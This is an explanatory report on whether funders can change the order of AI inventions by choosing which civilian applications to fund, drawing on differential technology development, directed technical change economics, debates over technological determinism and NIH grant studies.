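# Can funders steer AI research by choosing which civilian applications to fund?

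## What it means to steer research through its applications

Governments, charities and companies that fund artificial intelligence (AI) research have to decide which practical problems it should serve. A funder with a fixed budget might have to choose between good proposals for a system that designs vaccines, one that drives cars on public roads, and one that monitors crops from the air. Vaccine design, road driving and crop monitoring are application domains, the practical fields in which researchers intend their work to be used.

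Most funders would compare the three projects by their expected benefits, such as illnesses prevented or harvests saved. Some also ask what else the work makes possible. All three involve capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more rather than safer or easier to understand. The new abilities also have uses outside the domain being funded. Software for designing vaccines relies on much of the same biology as software for designing toxins. A vehicle that finds its way without a driver can carry weapons. A program that counts diseased plants in aerial photographs is similar to one that counts tanks. If the choice of domain affects which of these abilities are developed first, a funder could use that choice to make the future somewhat safer without prohibiting any research.

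### The order of inventions

This hope comes from an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival. Bostrom argued that bans are weak because many independent states can develop a commercially attractive technology, and some work that needs no rare materials or large factories will escape notice. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a machine that copies itself in the wild, where a single breach could be fatal. Bostrom thought people could instead influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. The paper advised them to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all technologies that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs,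 protective gear and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if people eventually invent everything possible. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that protection should ideally arrive before the thing it protects against, and that where it cannot, a shorter gap leaves less time for disaster. The researcher Anders Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that nothing in principle stopped people from inventing vaccines before they began long sea voyages. Had they done so, the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that Europeans brought. Bostrom concedes, however, that a head start for the defenders is no lasting solution where attack keeps its advantage over defence even once both technologies are mature.

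Sandberg was also one of five authors who turned the idea into a proposal for research policy. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones, so that they arrive in a safer order. It takes climate policy as its precedent, because the advance of low-emission technologies showed that timing can curb a harm. Efforts at responsible innovation had mostly tried to improve technologies one at a time, but this proposal calls on governments and foundations to consider how the technologies across a whole portfolio affect one another's risks, and which ones reduce them. The paper presents this as one approach among several, not as a replacement for wider governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the approach but kept its substance.

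The scheme sorts technologies into four kinds. The table's definitions follow the authors' announcement of their preprint (2022). The first example comes from Bostrom and the other three from Sandberg.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs |
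| Safety | Modifies a risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at a fossil-fuel power plant |
| Defensive | Lowers the risk without modifying the risky technology | Seat belts |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits at less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels |

The categories overlap, since a seat belt is part of a car, and people disagree about where particular technologies belong. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives several examples. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield for the United States looks defensive, yet many analysts thought that a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. People disagree about whether geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is a remedy or a threat. Even vaccines, which Nielsen considers protective on balance, can help an aggressor who withholds them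 from an enemy. Opinions also change as people come to fear different things. In 2002 Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help against dangerous nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify work on superintelligence as risk reduction. Nielsen thinks this is a practical problem because funders already use such labels to decide where money goes, and a wrong label could do more harm than good.

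The label "civilian" is easier for a funder to apply, but it is not one of the four kinds. Vaccine design at least aims at a defensive product. Crop monitoring protects nobody from a dangerous technology, so the case for funding it has to be indirect, namely that the money would draw researchers and effort into a harmless field and away from whatever they would otherwise have built. That argument needs stronger assumptions than the one for vaccines. It works only if the researchers would otherwise have done something riskier, and if what they learn about crops is of little use elsewhere.

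### How results leave the field that paid for them

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both civilian and military ends, or both benefit and harm. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that take over AI research, gives the example of software that finds security flaws, which defenders can use to repair their systems and attackers can use to break into those systems. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) describes investment in dual-use technology large enough that it could change which countries compete in AI.

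Dual use refers to what a technology could do, while transfer is the actual movement of methods, data, tools or people from the funded field to another use. Economists call this spillover. The transfer rate, σ, is the progress in the harmful use per unit of progress in the funded use. If a grant improves vaccine-design software by ten points on some scale, and the same work improves toxin design by two points on a comparable scale, σ is 0.2. At σ = 1 both uses advance equally, which is the case Bostrom described in 2002 when he called developments that help offence and defence equally "neutral" for security. Above 1, the grant advances the harmful use more than the funded one. The ratio is hard to measure because vaccines and toxins have no natural common scale.

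What moves can take several forms, and they differ in how easily they travel.

Ideas can spread to anyone who reads them. Sandberg recounts how Pyotr Ufimtsev, working in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work out of the open literature, and American engineers then translated Ufimtsev's book and drew on it for the US stealth bomber. The censors had a strong incentive to foresee this use and did not, which is a reason for caution about plans that depend on predicting where results will go.

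Code spreads almost as freely. In the 1990s, the US government used export controls to try to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, but they largely failed. Sandberg attributes this to the portability of algorithms and programs and to the growth of trade on the internet.

A trained AI model is also a file containing the values of a very large number of internal parameters, which are set during training. Anyone who has a copy can run the model or train it further on their own examples, usually for far less than the original training cost. A model built only to spot mildew on wheat gives its new owner a modest start on other tasks, but a general-purpose model gives a much bigger one. Developers train general-purpose models, such as those behind today's chatbots, on broad material, and people use the same model in many fields. An improvement that one group of users paid for may be available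 to all the others on the same day, so it becomes less meaningful to speak of "the funded field."

Researchers share data as datasets, collections of examples used to train or test a model. A driving dataset might hold a million street photographs with an outline around every pedestrian. It would probably be of little use to someone who wants to find submarines. A benchmark adds a common task and a score, such as the percentage of pedestrians that a program finds. Research groups can then compare methods, and they tend to concentrate on whatever raises the score. A funder who pays for a benchmark may therefore steer many groups that never receive a grant. However, the winning method may work just as well on photographs of something else.

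Hardware is the slowest to spread. Nielsen points to ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict its sales to China, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to copy the technology. This fits Sandberg's finding from the history of bans that controls hold better where a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, and fail where people can develop it cheaply and out of sight.

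People can take unwritten knowledge with them when they change employers, and licences on datasets or code don't prevent this. In *Silicon Valley Goes To War*, Fang (2026) describes a technology industry whose talent once promised consumers convenience and now embraces military work.

### Other levers

Choosing which domain to fund is one of several ways to influence what AI does, and an argument for one way does not necessarily support the others.

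A funder or government can instead steer research by method, whatever the field. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), which concerns conflicts between controlling AI systems and treating them well, suggests prohibiting certain architectures (the internal designs of AI models) while letting developers continue to build narrow tools and assistants. A funder could do something similar by supporting single-purpose models in medicine, transport and farming and declining to support general-purpose ones.

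Restricting access happens after results exist. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1952, the government can order inventors to keep a patent application secret for national security reasons. According to Sandberg, the system appears to have kept inventions out of the public domain, and it reduced later invention and commercial use even where officials had lifted the order. Secrecy can fail, as Bostrom notes, because someone else may make the same discovery independently.

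Regulating use limits what people do with knowledge without restricting the knowledge itself. The 1995 United Nations protocol on blinding laser weapons banned them before any army had used them in battle. Rules can also govern pace. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who caps how quickly a technology scales up, chiefly to learn whether it is dangerous. In the paper, waiting is also valuable where harms are harder to repair at large scale, because it leaves time to write rules or find technical remedies.

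Compared with these, choosing a domain acts very early and requires no power over anyone, which is much of its attraction. Stopping a technology requires nearly everyone able to build it to abstain, but Sandberg observes that a single willing funder is enough to start a useful one. Offering a field new money also provokes less opposition than threatening to cut it off. The drawback is that everyone else stays free to pursue the harmful use. For the same reason, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about "defensive acceleration", a recent, related idea that relies on building protective technologies faster. The defences would have to be good enough in every field where an attack could be catastrophic. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a ban can be worth having even if it does not stop everyone, just as a door lock is worth having even though it will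 not stop a determined burglar.

### Three questions for the evidence

Sandbrink and his co-authors say their approach requires the ability to foresee what a technology will do and to change how soon it arrives. For a funder choosing among civilian domains, these requirements raise three questions that evidence can address.

Funders usually try to steer research through a targeted call, a funding competition restricted to a topic they choose. How much this changes what researchers work on depends on additionality, the share of a grant that produces work which would not have happened without it. A laboratory that already planned to study crop images may submit its existing plan to the new competition, or another funder may have been ready to pay for the work. Similar substitution occurs when a funder withdraws money. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal funding for research that creates,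 destroys or harms human embryos, but private funders kept funding the field, several states contributed their own money, and the research continues today.

Whether results stay in the funded field depends on the rate at which they transfer to other fields. A funder needs at least a rough idea of this transfer rate in advance, for the particular mix of ideas, code, models, data, hardware and people that a project will produce.

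The lead a grant gives defenders may be too short to matter. Suppose a grant brings a vaccine-design tool forward by twelve months and its harmful counterpart forward by nine, a gain of three months. Bostrom held that even a little extra time can help, but a vaccine design protects nobody until the vaccine is made and distributed. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the thing to watch for dual-use abilities in general is how far defenders can deploy their applications before harmful uses spread. If testing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine takes two years, a three-month lead covers an eighth of the time needed.

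## When choosing an application should change the order of inventions, in theory

Economists have asked since the 1930s why inventors work on one kind of technology and neglect another. In the modern theory, called directed technical change, research is an investment, and researchers go wherever they expect the best return. A funder can use this theory to work out when a few years of funding will keep attracting researchers to a field after the money stops, and when those researchers will return to their old fields.

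### What pulls research towards a field

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two main forces that influence which inventions are developed. The price effect favours inventions that use a scarce input, because goods made with it are expensive. The market size effect favours inventions that use an abundant input, because they will have more users. Which effect is stronger depends on how readily goods made with one input can replace goods made with the other. Economists measure this as the elasticity of substitution, ε. If one good becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the other and buyers shift their relative purchases by 3 per cent, ε is 3.

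Ten years later Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied the theory to climate policy. Their model has a clean sector and a dirty one, whose products combine into a single final good. In each period every scientist picks a sector and then works on one of its machines, drawn at random. The scientist succeeds with probability η. Success makes the machine better by a fixed percentage and earns the scientist one period of monopoly profit. The next inventor starts from the improved machine. The expected profit from clean research, divided by the expected profit from dirty research, is

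(η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

Here c and d stand for clean and dirty, p is the price of a sector's product, L is the number of workers using its machines, A is the average quality of those machines in the previous period, and α is the weight of machines, as opposed to labour, in production. When the expression is above 1, clean research pays better.

Prices draw research towards the backward sector, because its product is more expensive. Market size, represented by the number of workers, draws research towards the sector with more customers for new machines. Accumulated knowledge draws it towards the advanced sector, because a 10 per cent improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10 per cent improvement to a poor one. When buyers can easily substitute one product for the other, market size and knowledge together outweigh price, and research goes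 to whichever sector is already ahead.

As an invented example, suppose that α is one third, ε is 3, scientists are equally likely to succeed in either sector, and dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones. Clean research then pays about 40 per cent as much as dirty research, so every scientist chooses the dirty sector. Its lead grows, and the next year clean research pays even less by comparison. This is called path dependence, which means that early steps make a path harder to leave, even when a better one exists.

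A temporary subsidy can break the pattern. In the example, it would have to raise the profits from clean research by roughly 150 per cent to make every scientist switch. If clean machines then improved by 2 per cent a year, they would catch up in about 35 years. At that point the government could end the subsidy, because the clean sector's lead would attract scientists without it. If the government waited ten years to start, and dirty machines improved at the same pace in the meantime, the gap would grow from a factor of 2 to about 2.4, and the subsidy would have to last about 45 years.

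Moving scientists to clean research does not always end the harm. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a temporary research subsidy prevents an environmental disaster only if the elasticity ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 in the example, and the environment starts in good enough condition. With a lower elasticity, say 1.2, all research can move to the clean sector and dirty production still grows, by about 0.4 per cent a year when clean machines improve by 2 per cent. This happens because clean progress makes the economy richer, so people buy more of both products. If ε is below 1, the products are complements and research shifts towards whichever sector is behind, so a temporary subsidy has no effect on where scientists work in the long run.

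The optimistic version of the model may not apply to civilian AI funding, because it depends on the clean product taking customers away from the dirty one. A power company can replace coal with solar panels, but an army can't replace tank-finding software with a crop monitor. Better crop monitors therefore don't reduce the army's demand for that software or its willingness to pay for the research. The model also assumes a fixed number of scientists, so anyone who joins one sector must leave the other. In practice, a grant may fund a student or someone from an unrelated field, in which case the harmful field loses no one.

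Path dependence in researchers' skills carries over more easily. Dugoua and Moscona (2025) point out in their review, *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, that researchers who switch specialism have to retrain and lose output. In the studies they review, carmakers' past patents strongly predict whether their next ones will be clean or dirty, and when higher gas prices led to more clean patents, nearly all of them came from firms that already specialised in clean technology. This helps a funder who has built up a field, since its researchers will tend to stay. It also suggests that a new grant competition may draw in few outsiders and mostly pay people already in the field.

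Sometimes a field stalls because everyone is waiting for someone else to commit, rather than for lack of money. Dugoua and Moscona call this coordination failure and distinguish it from path dependence. Carmakers once hesitated between hydrogen fuel cells and batteries because each needed its own supply chain and refuelling or charging network. Rapid improvement in lithium-ion batteries, rather than a government decision, settled the matter, and companies and national research programmes followed. In such a field, a public commitment or a common standard may achieve more than its cost would suggest. A shared AI benchmark could plausibly work the same way, by giving scattered groups reason to expect others to work on the problem too.

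### When one field can borrow from another

Acemoglu and colleagues assume in their climate model that a better oil rig does nothing to improve solar panels. They note that their conclusions still hold if sectors borrow some knowledge from each other, provided that a clean sector that is far ahead advances almost entirely on its own knowledge.

Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, builds a model around such borrowing. Tesla's engineers made their first prototype by taking the engine out of a petrol car and filling the space with batteries. The Bell Labs inventors of the modern solar cell used earlier semiconductor research on silicon. When researchers can borrow like this, a technology doesn't start from nothing, so it can begin to develop without an enormous subsidy. But borrowing also stops any technology from getting very far ahead, since researchers working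 on its rivals can copy from it. The model therefore implies that, for a given amount of borrowing and ease of substitution, a policy can bring rapid change or a large lasting shift, but not both.

Donald then estimates the borrowing from citations between US patents and simulates a $51 carbon price combined with a subsidy for clean innovation equivalent to a 30 per cent tax credit. In the long run, the quality of clean technology relative to dirty technology rises by 92 per cent in transport and 99 per cent in electricity generation. Half of the adjustment takes 83 years in transport and 97 years in electricity. These figures are for American energy and vehicles, and AI methods surely turn over faster than power stations, but a lasting effect can still be slow to arrive.

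How much technologies borrow from one another is uncertain. Jee and Srivastav (2022) examined patent citations from 1976 to 2020 and found that the vast majority of clean technologies do not cite dirty ones directly, although they are connected indirectly. Estimates of borrowing therefore depend on how one treats these indirect links.

In climate policy, borrowing helps the technology the government wants, because clean technology is behind. But if civilian AI funding puts a benign use ahead, borrowing can help the harmful use catch up. The transfer rate σ measures this borrowing. When σ is high, the funder may still succeed at first, but the lead is hard to keep.

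### The case for steering AI

Funders need to steer innovation only if the market doesn't already pick the best direction. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* shows that the market's direction can be systematically wrong when products harm outsiders or when profit margins differ between industries.

AI research shows some signs of narrowing. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) sorted a large collection of AI preprints by topic and found that the variety of topics had stagnated in recent years. Work involving private companies was less varied and more influential than academic work, and it concentrated on methods that need large amounts of data and computing power, at the expense of applications such as health. The paper compares this with older cases of lock-in, such as early military demand committing nuclear power to the light-water reactor, a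 design less suitable for civilian use. Chance also shaped AI, because the graphics processors that chip makers developed for video games happened to suit deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Researchers had known many of deep learning's key ideas since the 1950s and 1980s, but could not use them at scale until the 2010s.

Patents that relied on government money have also had an outsized influence on later AI inventions. *The direction of technical change in AI* (Iori, Martinelli and Mina, 2021) traced the citations among 114,670 US patents in AI and measured how far each one influenced the chains of invention that followed. Among the patents that relied on government money, those filed by public agencies themselves had the most influence. The effect was strongest in the early phases and weakened as private incentives took over. Agencies may have backed the most promising topics,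 although the result held when the study tried to correct for this. The study measured influence on later AI patents, not whether AI became more civilian or more military. The Navy, Army and Air Force filed 63 per cent of the agencies' 929 patents.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, turned arguments of this kind into a programme in its essay *Preparing for Launch* (2025). IFP regards AI as especially path-dependent because general-purpose models have a vast range of possible applications and many dangerous abilities also have protective uses, so it can matter a great deal which application people develop first. AI also advances unevenly. Progress is fast in fields with plenty of data that computers can process, where people can check answers quickly and use the results without long delays. Programming meets these conditions better than particle physics, which depends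 on slow and expensive experiments.

Funders can change some of those conditions. IFP points to scientific datasets on hard drives in government agencies and universities that are unavailable because of old regulations or because nobody can make money from them. Releasing one could speed up the application it supports and, IFP argues, even reverse the order in which an offensive and a defensive ability appear. Markets are also likely to neglect some work altogether, such as AI that tests treatments nobody can patent. A grant for such work is less likely to pay for something that would have happened anyway.

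The essay also offers precedents. The Human Genome Project put genetic sequences in the public domain and helped to prevent broad patents on them. Operation Warp Speed, a US programme, produced a COVID-19 vaccine in nine months. These show that governments can change the timing of a technology when they spend heavily and know exactly what they want. They are weaker evidence that a foundation could do the same by funding crop monitoring instead of drones. IFP concedes that almost any proposal looks small beside private investment in AI, and that forecasting is very hard. The transformer, the design behind most leading models, came out of Google's efforts to improve search and sell advertisements.

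Even where people foresee a danger correctly, the right protection depends on the field. In computer security, defenders can deploy a new ability about as quickly as attackers, so accelerating defence may be enough. In biology, vaccines and protective equipment take time to reach people, and IFP also wants controls, such as screening by companies that make DNA to order. Sandbrink et al., who propose influencing the order in which technologies are developed, conclude only that foreseeing technologies' effects and changing their relative timing are both "sometimes viable".

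### Whether the order is already fixed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone now chooses. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. Their argument still deserves an answer, because if they are right about the order, funders cannot change it by choosing which applications to fund.

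Their best evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran a jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain the next month. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were normal in science and that single ones needed a special explanation.

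Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact reached similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. The civilisation had been separate from his own for more than 10,000 years. Bans also have a poor record against technologies with no good substitute. Catholic monarchies failed to contain the printing press, and smugglers carried British machine designs abroad despite an export ban. Nuclear power was easier to restrict because people could burn coal or gas instead. Barnett and colleagues accept that the world has so far held back from human cloning, but note that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

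Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, disputes both the history and the logic of the determinist thesis. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. Drago also thinks that no evidence could disprove the thesis. Its supporters can say that a technology developed ahead of its time offered no decisive advantage, and they can say the same of a possible technology that nobody developed. Drago has a stake in the argument as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to assist individual people rather than replace them.

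Simultaneous invention does show that a grant to one inventor in a crowded field is likely to achieve little that wouldn't have happened anyway. If von Ohain had given up, the world would apparently have had a running jet engine from another inventor a month later. Funding one of two inventors who are that close therefore brings the invention forward by only about a month.

Whittle and von Ohain succeeded with the jet engine a month apart, but this does not show that the date was fixed. They worked in the same decade, with access to much the same science and with governments that wanted faster aircraft. If someone had developed the necessary materials ten years earlier, both might have succeeded earlier, still a month apart. Such coincidences show that the last step in an invention tends to come soon after the ones before it, but not what sets the date of those earlier steps. Lists of coincidences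 are also a biased sample, because they omit inventions that were possible for centuries but that nobody made.

Barnett and colleagues estimate the delay directly in one case. They calculate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Two years would be long enough to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine in the example used earlier, though it is short in the history of technology. The 2020 date itself depended on decades of spending on chips for video games, so it could have been earlier or later.

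The Aztec comparison is too coarse to show whether the order of inventions can change, because two societies that both acquired cities and tax collectors within 10,000 years may have done so thousands of years apart and in a different order. The wheel does not completely refute the determinists, since the failure was more in using the invention than in inventing it. But funders care about use as well.

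The failure of bans shows that determined people eventually get a powerful technology, but Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can delay them. Delay is the aim for someone trying to develop a defence before the threat arrives. IFP's history of nuclear weapons gives an example. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 20 countries might have them by the end of 1964. Two more countries had acquired them by then, and only four have done so since.

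The order of inventions matters most, and even the determinists' view leaves funders some room to change it. Determinists describe technology as a tree of dependencies, in which lenses must come before telescopes. The tree fixes the order of inventions along a branch, but not which of two separate branches grows first. Software for designing vaccines and software for designing toxins both depend on knowing how proteins fold, but neither has to wait for the other. As Drago puts it, nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Funding research on protein folding brings both uses closer, while funding work specific to vaccines, such as collecting data on how patients respond to particular doses, could change which comes first.

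Renewable energy is Drago's main example of a changed order. Governments subsidised it while it was still uncompetitive, and its share of the world's electricity rose from 18 per cent in 2000 to about 30 per cent in recent years, according to Dugoua and Moscona's review. But solar power is an almost perfect substitute for coal, so the economic theory already predicts success here, and Barnett and colleagues also expect people to have a choice. The remaining disagreement is about harmful technologies with no benign substitute. The historical examples on either side don't rule out changing the order in those cases, but the funder will have to do it by getting the benign technology developed sooner, with little hope that the harmful one will lose its customers.

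### How much of a lead a grant can buy

A small model, original to this report, shows what that requires. Suppose a benign use and a harmful use must each reach some level of performance before anyone can deploy them. The benign use advances at a steady g_B units a year and the harmful use at g_H. A grant gives the benign use a one-off gain of x units and the harmful use a gain of σx units, where σ is the transfer rate.

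The benign use now arrives x/g_B years sooner, because that is how long it would have taken to make the same progress without the grant. The harmful use arrives σx/g_H years sooner. The lead of the benign use over the harmful one therefore changes by

x × (1/g_B − σ/g_H)

This is positive only if σ is less than g_H/g_B. The table shows two cases with the same grant and transfer rate (x = 1 and σ = 0.5).

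| | Slow benign use, fast harmful use | Fast benign use, slow harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Benign progress a year, g_B | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful progress a year, g_H | 2 | 0.5 |
| Benign use arrives sooner by | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| Harmful use arrives sooner by | 0.25 years | 1 year |
| Change in the benign lead | +0.75 years | −0.5 years |
| The grant helps only if σ is below | 2 | 0.25 |

A grant can be unsafe even when it helps the benign use more than the harmful one, that is, when σ is below 1. In the second case, the harmful use receives only half as much progress as the benign one, but it was advancing so slowly that half a unit brings it forward by a year. In the first case, the grant would still help at σ = 1.5, because the harmful use was advancing fast enough to make the same progress soon without it.

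The model also makes it easier to compare vaccines and toxins, which have no common scale. If someone measures harmful progress in units half the size, both σ and g_H double, so σ/g_H stays the same. A funder can therefore estimate how many years of ordinary progress the project would save the benign field and how many it would save the harmful one. Both are hard to estimate, but specialists can at least debate them in years.

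This complicates IFP's advice to work where AI already advances quickly. A fast field may yield more progress for the same money, which raises x. But raising x makes the change in the lead larger without altering its direction, and a high g_B lowers the transfer rate that the funder can tolerate. The best target is a benign use that has advanced slowly for a reason money can fix, such as a missing dataset, and whose harmful counterpart is already advancing quickly.

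Additionality, written a, enters as a multiplier. The real gain is ax, and the lead changes by

ax × (1/g_B − σ/g_H)

With additionality at a = 0.4, the gain of 0.75 years shrinks to 0.3 years and the loss of 0.5 years shrinks to 0.2. In this formula, low additionality shrinks a grant's benefit or harm but can never turn a benefit into a harm, or a harm into a benefit.

That holds only if the rest of the money has no significant effect. A laboratory that gets a grant for work it had already planned can spend its own money on something else. If, in the first case, it spends the savings on the harmful use and achieves 0.6 units there, that use arrives 0.3 years sooner and the whole gain disappears. Researchers changing fields can have the opposite effect. If the grant in the second case drew people out of the harmful field and reduced progress there by 0.25 units, the harmful use would arrive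 half a year later than it otherwise would, enough to cancel the loss.

The model leaves out path dependence, the starting point of the economic theory. A grant that trains people or creates a widely used dataset may raise a field's speed as well as advancing it once. If the benign use has 10 units to go, raising its speed, g_B, from 1 to 1.1 brings it forward by about 11 months, and by more if the goal is further away. The harmful use may speed up too, if it can keep borrowing from the benign work. The model also assumes steady speeds, but rivals may respond to a breakthrough by spending more, and a single missing component can hold up a field for years. The formula ignores the time that transfer can take, which gives the benign use a temporary advantage. If one project feeds several harmful uses, the relevant lead is the benign use's lead over whichever harmful use arrives first.

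The model treats a longer lead as good in itself, which makes sense only if the benign use protects people from the harmful one. Crop monitoring offers no such protection, so the funder has to compare the σx/g_H years by which the harmful use comes sooner with any delay the grant causes by drawing researchers away.

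## What grant data show about targeted research money

The best evidence on whether grants can steer research comes from American medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds more research than any other body, and its records cover who applied, who received money, what they published and which patents later cited their papers. Economists can compare its targeted calls with its open competitions, in which scientists propose their own topics. There is less evidence from other fields. The review chapter *Scientific Grant Funding* notes that scholars have studied grants less than prizes or patents, perhaps because grants are so common that people overlook them.

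### The price of a small change of direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used the NIH's targeted calls for proposals to estimate how much money a scientist would want to work on something slightly different.

That requires a measure of the distance between a call and a scientist's earlier work. Myers used an algorithm, also in use at the National Library of Medicine, that scores how similar two texts are. For every topic that could appear in texts a and b, the algorithm multiplies the topic's weight in a by its weight in b, and then adds up the results:

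Sim(a, b) = w₁(a) × w₁(b) + w₂(a) × w₂(b) + …

A topic's weight in a text rises with the number of times the text mentions it and is inversely proportional to the square root of the topic's frequency in the literature. Suppose a call and a scientist's papers mention cells and dengue fever equally often, but cells are 100 times as common as dengue in the literature. Dengue then has ten times the weight of cells in each text, so it adds 100 times as much to the similarity score. Two texts therefore score as similar when they share uncommon topics, and general vocabulary counts for little.

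Myers then looked at which scientists applied to which calls, allowing for the money on offer and the likely number of competitors. Myers estimated that a change of one standard deviation in similarity mattered as much to a scientist as a fourfold change in expected grant funding. In Myers's example, a scientist's last paper tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. An average one, by the standards of NIH applicants, would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys. The scientist would want about four times as much expected funding to choose the second project, even though the two would look nearly the same to an outsider.

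Expected money is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. As an invented example, a one in ten chance of a $1.6 million grant is worth $160,000. If the dengue trial offers that much, the other project has to offer $640,000, such as a four in ten chance of a grant the same size.

The American Economic Association's short summary of the study, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), reports that being among the 1 per cent of scientists whose work most resembled a call had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. More money also drew more applications, but had a much weaker effect. Since a scientist at the 80th percentile is still closer to the topic than four out of five colleagues, a targeted call appeals mainly to a very small group.

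On this evidence, a call for crop-monitoring software would draw most of its applicants from people who already write very similar software, which suggests low additionality. However, Myers observed who applied, not what they would have done without the call, so the study does not measure additionality. It also finds that scientists who pursue targeted grants are more productive, perhaps by enough to more than offset the extra cost. This finding is more encouraging for a funder who wants results on a topic than for one who hopes to draw people away from dangerous work.

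The NIH doesn't choose its topics at random, which makes it harder to estimate how much money influences what scientists study. Staff told Myers that they often use calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may have had good reasons for avoiding those areas, and if officials attach the most money to the least popular ones, the estimate will understate money's influence. Requests from Congress bias the estimate the other way, because they tend to concern diseases with many patients and good scientific prospects. The NIH can also broaden a direct request. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus, but the NIH call that invited work on a Zika vaccine also covered many drug-resistant bacteria and emerging viruses.

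### What happens to researchers who move

The further scientists and inventors move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tends to have. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) documents this pattern across 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents. Larger moves were also associated with a lower chance of publication and less effect on the market. The penalty appears in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

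Scientists may move because their old work was going badly, in which case the move itself doesn't cause the penalty. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at unexpected events that pushed researchers out of an area or pulled them into a new one. The penalty was still substantial, including among those who turned to COVID-19. The pandemic came close to the best conditions a funder could hope for, since the problem was urgent and everyone understood the goal. This suggests that researchers who move for targeted funding would face a penalty too.

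Researchers also benefit from staying in their field. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares the same researchers at different times and finds that an increase of one standard deviation in specialisation raises citations per paper by about 25 per cent. The benefit shrinks over a career but does not become a loss at any career stage in the data. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* finds that the most productive scientists switch topics less than others in the first 12 years of their careers and more than others later. This is only a correlation, and senior scientists with long publication lists may simply have more freedom to try things, so it does not show that funders would do better to redirect established scientists than beginners.

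Funding students instead only partly avoids this problem. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programmes who want to change discipline are at a disadvantage even before they have a reputation or network to lose. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to publish exceptional work. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage at admission. The evidence on letters is only suggestive, but funders might do some good by paying for contact between fields, such as joint supervision, as well as for topics.

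A grant that redirects people therefore produces less progress than the same grant to specialists, at least at first. Specialists are better at the work but were more likely to do it anyway, a trade-off that funders can't easily avoid. The difficulty of switching fields does offer some protection after the grant ends, because a person who has spent five years on crop diseases would also be less productive after moving into weapons. The amount of protection depends on how different the two jobs are for that person. A specialist in aerial photographs, for example, may find it easy to switch from detecting mildew to detecting tanks.

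### Whether public money displaces private money

If the NIH funds work that a drug company would otherwise have funded, the grant mostly changes who pays, which economists call crowding out. Simply comparing well-funded and poorly funded areas can't detect this, because public agencies and companies both put money into promising science. After the success of the leukaemia drug Gleevec, for instance, both had reason to spend more on research into how cancer cells signal to one another. Patents would then have increased after public funding rose, even if that funding had achieved nothing.

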